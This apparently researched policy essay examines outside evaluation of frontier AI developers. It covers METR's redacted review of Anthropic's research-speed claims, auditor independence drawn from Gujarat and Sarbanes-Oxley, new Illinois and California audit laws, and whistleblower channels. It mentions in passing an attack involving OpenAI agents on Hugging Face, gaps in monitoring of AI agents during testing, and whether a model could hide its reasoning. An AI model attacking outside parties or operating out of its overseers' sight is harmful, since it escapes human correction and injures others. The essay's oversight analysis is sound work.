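Anthropic's public risk report of August described the effect of AI on the company's research speed as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version that METR saw gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely to be too high than too low, but also called an overall effect above two plausible. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

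The public wording may have been literally true, but it misled readers about how close the figure was by giving a firm answer to a question on which Anthropic was privately unsure. Whether that makes it a misstatement depends on how important one considers the omitted uncertainty. METR's finding does not show that Anthropic meant to deceive anyone, and Anthropic gave METR the text that revealed the difference. METR's estimate for October does not settle the matter either, because it covers later models and measures how quickly their abilities improved rather than how much AI speeds up research.

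The difference also affected a safety judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the November report, and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company that sets its own thresholds has an interest in finding itself just below them, which makes a reader with access to the private figures especially useful.

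### Conclusions without most of the evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information before publication, but METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions. METR disclosed that it had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

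Readers therefore know that Anthropic removed important evidence, whereas readers of METR and Redwood's summary on OpenAI could not have learned of such a removal from the evaluators. But they still can't judge whether METR interpreted the Anthropic evidence correctly. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, members of the METR team also disagreed with one another.

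A cautious reader relying only on the published benchmark evidence might settle on a figure well below two, since the estimate with all developers included is 1.4. thezvi reads METR as implying that it was allowed to show only part of its evidence and that the full case is stronger. That may be right, but showing ambiguous evidence to more people does not necessarily make it more convincing. Another team reading the same 100 pages might have estimated 1.5.

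In the earlier belief formula, r was high because METR's conclusions reached the public. But the redactions make it harder for outsiders to estimate d, METR's chance of detecting a false claim. Outsiders would need to see some of METR's reasoning to know how much its conclusions should change their minds.

One point in METR's favour is that it had regarded a marked acceleration as surprising before it saw the internal evidence, so it did not simply confirm what it expected to find.

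Publication is weaker evidence of Anthropic's willingness to release bad news. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may well have welcomed news that its products were improving twice as fast as before. The finding was awkward because Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown, but it did not seriously threaten the company's business. Outsiders have yet to see how Anthropic would redact a report that made its models look unsafe and made them harder to sell.

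The terms announced in October may turn out better. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the study of research speed began well before the company's pledge on embedded evaluators and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The newer terms let Anthropic redact only narrow categories, which UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch story, lists as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. If that list is complete, the permitted redactions would not obviously cover evidence about training compute or staff productivity. A report under these terms would show whether Anthropic keeps to them when the information is commercially valuable.

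### Trade secrets, security and missing standards

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets. McCandlish also argued that it would show competitors how to speed up too, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

The second reason is a real difficulty. Publishing more evidence from an ordinary audit usually makes the public safer or leaves it no worse off, whereas evidence that AI progress is dangerously fast may include instructions for making it faster. But a company could use the same argument to remove almost anything of interest about its research, and outsiders can't tell whether a removed detail was dangerous or just embarrassing. The October terms partly address this by giving METR the right to say whether a redaction was justified.

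Reuters reported in October that companies feared evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes precautions that include six levels of confidentiality and limits on who inside METR knows what. In July, OpenAI kept its devices on the premises. Measures like these reduce the risk of a leak without reducing what an evaluator can see, but they don't help to decide what belongs in the public report.

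Apollo's agreement also lets OpenAI withhold information because of security risks, technical infeasibility or the protection of intellectual property. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Much of the evidence for an unfavourable finding about an unreleased model will also be confidential, so this rule depends on Apollo's freedom to explain how the redactions affected its conclusions.

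OpenAI's third defence is that embedded evaluation has no settled standards. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time and help establish best practice. METR had also called in May for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and to the public. But on 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic published its terms the next day. OpenAI announced its agreements a month later, so it had a model to follow and could have offered the same terms without an industry standard.

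Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the agreements walked back Altman's pledge. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why access was being negotiated at all when Altman had already promised it, and said nobody had a good answer. Korbak and Balesni have reason to be angry with OpenAI, but they saw from inside the company how it dealt with evaluators. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that in many cases OpenAI could also approve each member of an assessor's team.

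OpenAI's head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, replied that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That access could still fall short of the pledge, because employees can also message colleagues without asking the company first. OpenAI justified the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. The accord requires an outside evaluator but does not specify how much access the evaluator should have, so an agreement can satisfy it while providing far less access than Altman promised in September.

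thezvi considers the four assessments worthwhile as a first phase, since nobody forced OpenAI to start them, and hopes the company will use them as a bridge to wider access. Some of the dispute over redaction may also have a solution that needs no further publication. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could put METR's full report in front of people with no commercial interest in it. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality, could also read the redacted evidence and publish only whether it agreed with METR.

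## Who chooses, pays and licenses the auditor

A second evaluator would add little if the company picked one it expected to agree with the first. OpenAI and Anthropic chose the groups that examined them, negotiated what those groups could see and were free not to invite them back. This gives an evaluator a reason to avoid offending the company, even if the company doesn't pay it.

### What an honest report can cost an auditor

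Suppose an auditor discovers that a safety claim is false. Let V be the value of the future work it would lose by reporting this. If it gives the company a clean report instead, someone may later expose that report as false. Let q be the probability of exposure, and L what exposure would cost the auditor in fines, reputation or the loss of a licence. An auditor that cared only about its own interests would report honestly only if

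qL > V

For example, if the client is worth 10 and only one false report in 20 comes to light, L has to exceed 200. Most auditors care about more than their own interests, so they won't necessarily lie if L is lower. The pressure can also weaken an audit without a lie, for instance if an auditor accepts a doubtful explanation or decides a finding isn't worth an argument.

Refusing payment does not reduce V to zero. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access to models and free tokens, which it could lose. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR said that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this had influenced its decision to let them withdraw silently and led it to set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. An auditor that loses a fee can look for another client or a charitable funder,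 but only OpenAI can provide access to OpenAI's logs. Readers know about this pressure because METR disclosed it, and METR would have looked more independent if it had not.

METR used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article on a California state senator's web page. The investigators spent it on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Even if a foundation had paid instead, the analysis would still have depended on a model closely related to those under investigation. To avoid that, METR would have needed another developer's model and permission from OpenAI to use it to analyze OpenAI's logs.

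### The Gujarat experiment

Companies in many industries choose and pay their own auditors, as Facebook did for the privacy assessments that a US regulator required. The best evidence of what happens when they lose that choice comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Many polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution control board. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board to test a different arrangement over two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

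Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 for the new arrangement and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. At the 233 plants, they changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
3. Engineers from independent technical colleges went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
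4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from chimneys), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that some auditors had invented them. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

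The same audit firms that had produced false reports for plants that hired them produced more accurate ones for plants they were assigned to. The improvement therefore did not come only from bringing in more honest auditors.

The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is small compared with the differences between plants. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters. The board concentrated its penalties on extreme violations, so these plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

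Since the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It does show that a licence alone is not enough, because the board already licensed the auditors in both groups.

The changes to selection and payment should work much the same way for AI, since nothing about them is specific to pollution. Repeating an AI auditor's work is harder than remeasuring a chimney's emissions, because two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model could hide its reasoning. A second team could more easily check facts, such as whether a model's filter was on in March or whether a test gives the same score again. The team would need a saved copy of the model and its logs, because the developer may have changed both within weeks.

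Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many audit firms. If only two groups are qualified to audit a frontier developer, choosing between them at random changes little, and each will expect to audit the same developer again. Gujarat's regulator could also order a plant to close. Without a regulator that acts on what auditors find, more accurate reports might not have reduced pollution at all.

### What changed in financial auditing after Enron

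Financial auditors are still paid by the companies they audit, but US law now limits what those companies can do with that influence. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In the previous year, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made four main changes for companies listed on US stock exchanges:

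- A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor, instead of the managers whose accounts it checks.
- An audit firm may not sell an audit client bookkeeping, the design of financial software or several other services.
- The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years, although the firm may stay.
- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) registers audit firms, inspects a selection of their audits and can fine or ban them. A levy on listed companies provides most of its funding.

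It is hard to tell how much these changes improved audits, because most of them arrived together and applied to almost everyone. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB could inspect only some of these auditors, because some foreign governments, including China's, had refused to allow inspections on their territory. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in the client's controls. Auditors therefore seem to be stricter when someone may check their work, even if the client still pays them.

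There is less support for forcing companies to change audit firms. Italy has long required this, and *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran et al., 2015) found higher costs and signs of lower quality in the first years after a change. New auditors have to learn how the company works, which would probably take even longer at a frontier developer. Rotating individual evaluators but keeping their organisation would lose less knowledge.

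Inspection has not made poor audits rare. The PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. It often picks risky audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Inspection also depends on auditors not knowing in advance which audits will be checked. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, paid a $50 million penalty after staff obtained secret lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and revised their work on those audits.

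A ban on auditors selling other services to their clients, like the one for accountants, would already affect OpenAI. Goodfire, one of its four assessors, would have to choose between helping the company's researchers debug models and auditing the results.

### Annual audits in Illinois

The White House Accord lets companies decide who chooses, pays and licenses the auditor. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord's promise to give "the public confidence that the technology is operating as intended". But although the accord has a board committee oversee the process, it doesn't require that committee to hire the auditor, so the managers responsible for the safeguards can pick the person who checks them. Companies could fix this without a new law by adopting the accountants' rule and having the committee hire the auditor.

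Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, those with annual revenues above $500 million must hire an auditor every year.

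The developer selects and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The law does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large gift of computing credit would count. The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on site and may restrict note-taking.

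The auditor's report must describe any material failure to comply, assess the company's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer has 30 days to publish the report and a summary. It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. State officials receive the redacted version too, so they can't readily check whether the auditor did a thorough job.

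The audit mostly tests whether a developer follows the safety framework it wrote for itself, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. But the audit also covers a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Auditing compliance with this ban may be the most useful part of the law when a company has already misstated something, because an outsider will have to compare the company's public claims with its internal records every year.

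The required audit does not cover the duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, which is in a separate section of the law. The company's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to incidents, and if it does, the auditor has to examine this. The auditor does not have to establish whether the company reported a particular incident to the state.

Developers that break the rules face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The law provides no penalty for careless auditors. It also doesn't create a register of auditors, limit how many years an auditor may serve, or explicitly ban auditors from selling the company other services.

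### California's register of auditors

Two California laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 regulate auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire one.

As enacted, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". A designated organisation must have technical expertise and must not depend operationally or managerially on the company it assesses. It may charge that company market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation that misrepresents its findings, has a conflict of interest or neglects cybersecurity. Each organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and changes in its funding, but need not report its findings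 about particular companies. A California Senate press release calls the framework voluntary.

AB 1405 is compulsory only for auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct an audit of AI controls needed for compliance with state law without registering. A registered auditor can't examine a system it helped to build, and it can't assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the company in the previous 12 months. The auditor's report must describe gaps in its evidence and access, which METR has done voluntarily. The report goes to the audited company, which has no duty under this law to publish it.

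Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and auditors may not punish employees who do. After giving the auditor a chance to correct or contest the problem, the agency can remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants meet most of these rules by following their profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. The board has an established system of discipline, but its investigators may know little about AI models.

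An earlier draft of the law, the March 2026 version preserved in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there while they take part in the audit, so they could apply the day after it ends. Frontier developers are among the best-paying employers for people with these skills, so for an individual evaluator, V can include a future salary as well as the next contract.

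Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors. A developer could choose an auditor for its Illinois audit that is licensed by California, whose scheme is voluntary for frontier developers. This would provide more protection than either state's law alone, but Illinois does not require it.

### Choosing the most lenient auditor

Licensing sets a minimum standard, and a company free to choose among licensed auditors may look for the one closest to that minimum. Suppose one licensed auditor catches 40% of false claims, another catches 90%, and both publish everything they find. A dishonest company would choose the first. An outsider who initially thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and can't tell how strict each auditor is, should therefore give it only a 63% chance of being true after a clean report. If a public body picked the auditor at random, the average chance of detection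 would be 65%, and a clean report would raise the probability that the claim is true to 74%. If everyone knew which auditor was stricter, an honest company could choose that one, and a clean report would raise the probability to 91%. Publishing auditors' records, including what they missed, could therefore provide some of the benefit of random assignment, or even more.

Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce objected in committee to an earlier draft of AB 1405 because AI auditing lacks objective standards for judging the quality of auditors. She warned that a register without such standards would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The head of the Transparency Coalition urged the same committee to pass the bill, calling it a good first step and testifying that businesses would not work without audited financial statements.

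The final law only partly answers Bennett. It requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups on standards, and these groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems best, but their employers have an interest in standards that are easy to meet.

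Experience with accountants suggests that a register works better if someone also inspects the auditors' work. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011) that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Those firms had tended to do poorer work than the ones that stayed. Neither Californian law requires the state to repeat a sample of AI audits. The state's agency will mostly depend on complaints, so q may stay low.

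A public body could take the choice away from companies altogether by adapting the Gujarat arrangement:

1. Each large developer pays a levy into a pool.
2. The body excludes auditors with conflicts of interest and assigns one of the rest by lot.
3. The auditor receives a fixed fee from the pool.
4. A second team repeats part of the work, without the auditor knowing in advance which part.

Illinois already has a limited form of levy, because its law charges large developers for the state's cost of administering it, but none of the three state laws uses such money to pay for audits. A pool's auditors would also need a legal right of access. OpenAI chose to give METR a wider set of data on the Hugging Face attack, and might share less with an auditor it doesn't know. A government that assigned auditors could abuse that power to protect a favoured company or harass a critic, which is one reason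 to assign them by lot. With very few qualified auditors, the second team might be the only other group able to do the audit.

| Design | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | What independence means | What becomes public | Who can discipline the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, voluntary | The company | Not specified | Not defined | Nothing required | Nobody |
| SB 813, California, voluntary | The company, if it wants an assessment | The company may | No operational or management dependence; fee not tied to the result | The agency's criteria; no duty to publish findings | Government Operations Agency |
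| AB 1405, California, registration from 2029 | Not specified | The company may | No interest that impairs objectivity; no auditing of one's own work | Details of registered auditors, not their reports | Government Operations Agency; Board of Accountancy for accountants |
| SB 315, Illinois, annual audits from 2028 | The company | The company may | No financial interest either way; fee not tied to the result | Summary and redacted report | No procedure in the law |
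| Assigned auditors paid from a pool, a proposal | A public body, by lot | Developers, through a levy | The company controls neither selection nor pay | Depends on the law | The public body |

### Whether an audit should protect a company in court

An early version of SB 813 would have rewarded developers for having their AI models certified. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if someone sued a developer over injury or damage caused by a model that a state-approved private body had certified at the time, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. To win, the injured person would have had to overcome that presumption with evidence.

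Such a reward gives developers a reason to volunteer for an audit that no law requires. But the protection would have been the same whether the certifier was strict or lenient, so developers would have had good reason to pick a lenient one. An injured person might have struggled to challenge the certificate, because the company holds most of the relevant evidence.

Legislators removed the presumption. Under the final law, an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable. A developer can still point to an audit in its defence, but the injured person can ask what the auditor examined and found.

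A developer that suspects its safeguards are weak may decide not to commission a voluntary audit, because a bad report could later become evidence against it. Voluntary audits would then miss the developers that most need them. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to commission audits.

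## Whistleblower hotlines and legal protection for staff

A whistleblower hotline lets employees report suspected wrongdoing, often anonymously. It can reveal facts that an auditor would miss, since an auditor visits a developer for a few weeks and may not know what to ask. Employees are there all year, and some of them know that a monitoring tool is off or that a public statement is wrong. But a hotline only helps if employees trust it enough to use it.

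### One report, from intake to outcome

Suppose an engineer learns that her manager has switched off the software that monitors AI agents during a test, because it slowed the test. The company has told customers that it monitors every such test. She opens the hotline's web page, which an outside contractor runs so that her message doesn't pass through the company's email. The form has fields for what happened, when, who knew and which records would prove it.

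An employee who uses the hotline can give her name in confidence, so that only a few investigators see it, or leave it out. If she stays anonymous, the contractor running the hotline gives her a case number and a password so she can log in later to answer questions. Investigators usually have questions because a first message rarely contains enough to act on. But if the company later sacks her, anonymity will make retaliation harder to prove, since her managers can say they never knew who had complained.

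A compliance officer then decides how urgent the report is and who should handle it. NAVEX, a company that runs hotlines for other firms, found a median of about 1.6 reports per 100 employees in 2023. At that rate, a developer with 5,000 staff would receive about 80 a year, many of them about bullying, pay or expenses. The officer has to spot the urgent ones among them, such as a dryly worded report of a disabled monitor, and keep each report away from anyone it accuses.

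Investigators should copy logs and messages before the manager hears of the complaint. They can ask several teams for similar records, so that the request looks routine and doesn't point to the engineer. If the report accuses a senior executive, or if management refuses to act, the case should go to independent directors with the money to hire their own lawyers and technical experts. A fixed rule for when to send them a case is safer than leaving the decision to the compliance officer, who works for the same management.

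The engineer also needs to hear back. European Union law gives employers seven days to acknowledge a report and, in general, three months to tell the person what they have done about it. Without an answer, she can't tell whether the investigation is slow or never began. After the case closes, a company that knows who she is should keep checking her pay, appraisals and assignments, because retaliation can come months later and look like an ordinary decision.

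### Where the process breaks in an AI company

Readers may still be able to work out who wrote an anonymous report. Forty people might be able to see from the logs that a monitor was off, but perhaps only six attended the meeting where a manager explained why. If an engineer who was there mentions the explanation in her report, a reader has a one-in-six chance of guessing that she wrote it. If she was one of two people who objected at the meeting, the chance is nearer one in two. She can protect herself by leaving out such details, but they may be what makes the report credible.

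The people a whistleblower accuses may also control the inquiry. Hotline complaints often go to the company's legal department, which also has to defend the company. If a developer is hurrying to release a model, the executives who could order a pause may be the ones who accepted the risk. OpenAI's disclosure framework has this weakness, because an employee who loses an argument over whether to publish an incident can appeal only to senior leadership.

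Hotlines are also better suited to broken rules than to bad judgement. The engineer has a fairly strong case because the company told customers something untrue. If it had told them nothing, switching off the monitor might have broken no law or company policy, and the compliance officer could have closed the case as a technical disagreement.

OpenAI executives may have dismissed staff warnings before the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to Sam Altman on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

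If that account is accurate, OpenAI's leaders knew about a gap in monitoring even if they didn't know what the agents were doing. The warning had already reached people with the power to act on it, so a hotline would have helped only if it had carried the warning past them to the board. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI's reply of 31 August to an earlier letter did not mention these warnings. Whether that omission amounts to concealment depends on what they had asked.

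### Evidence on hotlines and rewards

For *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes made inquiries to the hotlines of nearly 250 companies to test whether they worked. About a fifth had some obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, a wrong web link or an email address that returned his message. A board could easily run the same check on its own hotline. The check would reveal a broken channel, but not whether the company ignores complaints after acknowledging them.

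In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch compared NAVEX's records of internal reports at US public companies with later lawsuits and fines. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay less to settle them. In a 2018 summary for Harvard Business Review, they associated a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years.

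The hotlines may not have caused the difference, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat a lack of reports as good news. If a frontier developer announced that its staff had made no safety reports all year, outsiders should wonder whether staff were afraid to make them.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, covers 216 fraud cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that they lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

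Money seems to make people more willing to take that risk. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care companies receive a lot of public money, and the US False Claims Act lets a private person sue over fraud against the government and keep 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Other differences between industries could explain part of the gap. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) offers a better comparison, using differences in how federal appeals courts interpreted the Act. Where the courts' rulings made whistleblowing more rewarding, people filed more cases and the government joined or settled a larger share of them, which suggests that the extra cases were not mostly frivolous.

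Copying this for AI safety would be difficult, because the reward is a share of a penalty and the penalties are small. California's SB 53 pays no rewards. If it paid 10% to 30% of its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, an employee would receive $100,000 to $300,000, while a senior researcher might lose shares worth millions. A near-miss might produce no penalty at all. Rewards could also encourage employees to bypass the hotline and go straight to the government. The SEC's reward programme reduces this problem by letting people report to their company first. If they then contact the SEC within 120 days, it treats their report as made on the day they told the company.

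### Channels outside the company

California's SB 53 has protected some AI employees since January 2026. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that SB 53 sets the bar too high by requiring the danger to be catastrophic. This criticism does not cover the law's protection for reporting violations, which may prove more useful. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. An employee who can show that a published safety claim is false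 may therefore be protected without having to predict a disaster.

The definition of a covered employee is a more serious limit because it includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who discovers a disabled monitor might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected illegality. According to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

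Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who makes a report. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except for anyone accused in a report, who does not receive that report. These rules address some of the failures of ordinary hotlines, but a complaint about the chief executive could still be seen by the chief executive's close colleagues.

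In November 2025, the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if people wish. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of such breaches since 2 August 2026. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool but might struggle to enforce European protections against an American employer.

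The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. It also forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it. The SEC regulates what companies tell investors, so it could act on a false safety claim that investors relied on, but it would have less reason to act on a danger that the company had described accurately. Reporting to the SEC should become more useful as AI developers sell shares to the public.

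No US federal law yet protects AI workers who report dangerous but legal conduct. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover current and former employees and contractors who reasonably believe that a company has failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal whistleblower law has used this standard for decades, though mostly for government employees. They add that courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe.

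Under the bill, someone who proved retaliation would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. If the Labor Department had not decided the case within 180 days, the whistleblower could generally take it to a jury trial in federal court. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration first. But the bill doesn't mention shares, which may be worth more than salary at these companies, so a court would have to decide whether to compensate whistleblowers for losing them.

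The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company with authority to act. Its list of recipients does not include journalists, outside evaluators or organisations that an AI agent has harmed. If an OpenAI employee had discovered the company's role in the July attack before its managers did and told Hugging Face directly, the bill would not have clearly protected them.

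The bill has support but has not come to a vote. Twenty-two groups backed it in a letter to the committee responsible, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, lists the referral to that committee on 15 May 2025 as the latest formal action. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

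| Channel | Who has protection | What they can report | Who receives it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Employees responsible for managing critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger; violations of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, some people in the company | Excludes many engineers and contractors |
| EU AI Office tool and Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act | AI Office | Hard to enforce against employers outside the EU |
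| SEC programme | People who report to the SEC | Violations of securities law | SEC | Does not cover danger as such |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not in force | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, weak security, specific dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, some people in the company | Does not list evaluators, victims or the press |

Several charities help people choose between these channels. The Government Accountability Project and the National Whistleblower Center work across industries, while the AI Whistleblower Initiative, founded by Karl Koch, specialises in AI. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders question independent experts without revealing confidential material. Another group, Psst, stores people's accounts in an encrypted digital safe and looks for others with similar concerns. This matching helps people on small teams,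 because a company finds it harder to single out one person when three come forward together. But SB 53 and the federal bill do not list such groups as protected recipients, so employees have to be careful about what they share with them.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused even though he stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

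Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI sweeping powers over those shares. The documents cast doubt on his account, but a signature doesn't prove that he had read or remembered the terms. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it, keeping the promise only where it bound both sides.

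The provision could deter former employees from speaking without ever being enforced, so OpenAI's assurance that it had never enforced it did not show that the provision was harmless. Nobody can count the warnings that former employees decided not to give. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders who heard no criticism from former staff could not know that OpenAI had arranged their silence.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and for the freedom to go public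 if no adequate channel existed.

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy that October. The policy gives staff an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms that they may report to government agencies. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. Google and Meta had general codes of conduct for staff, but these gave outsiders little information about how the companies would handle a warning about a model.

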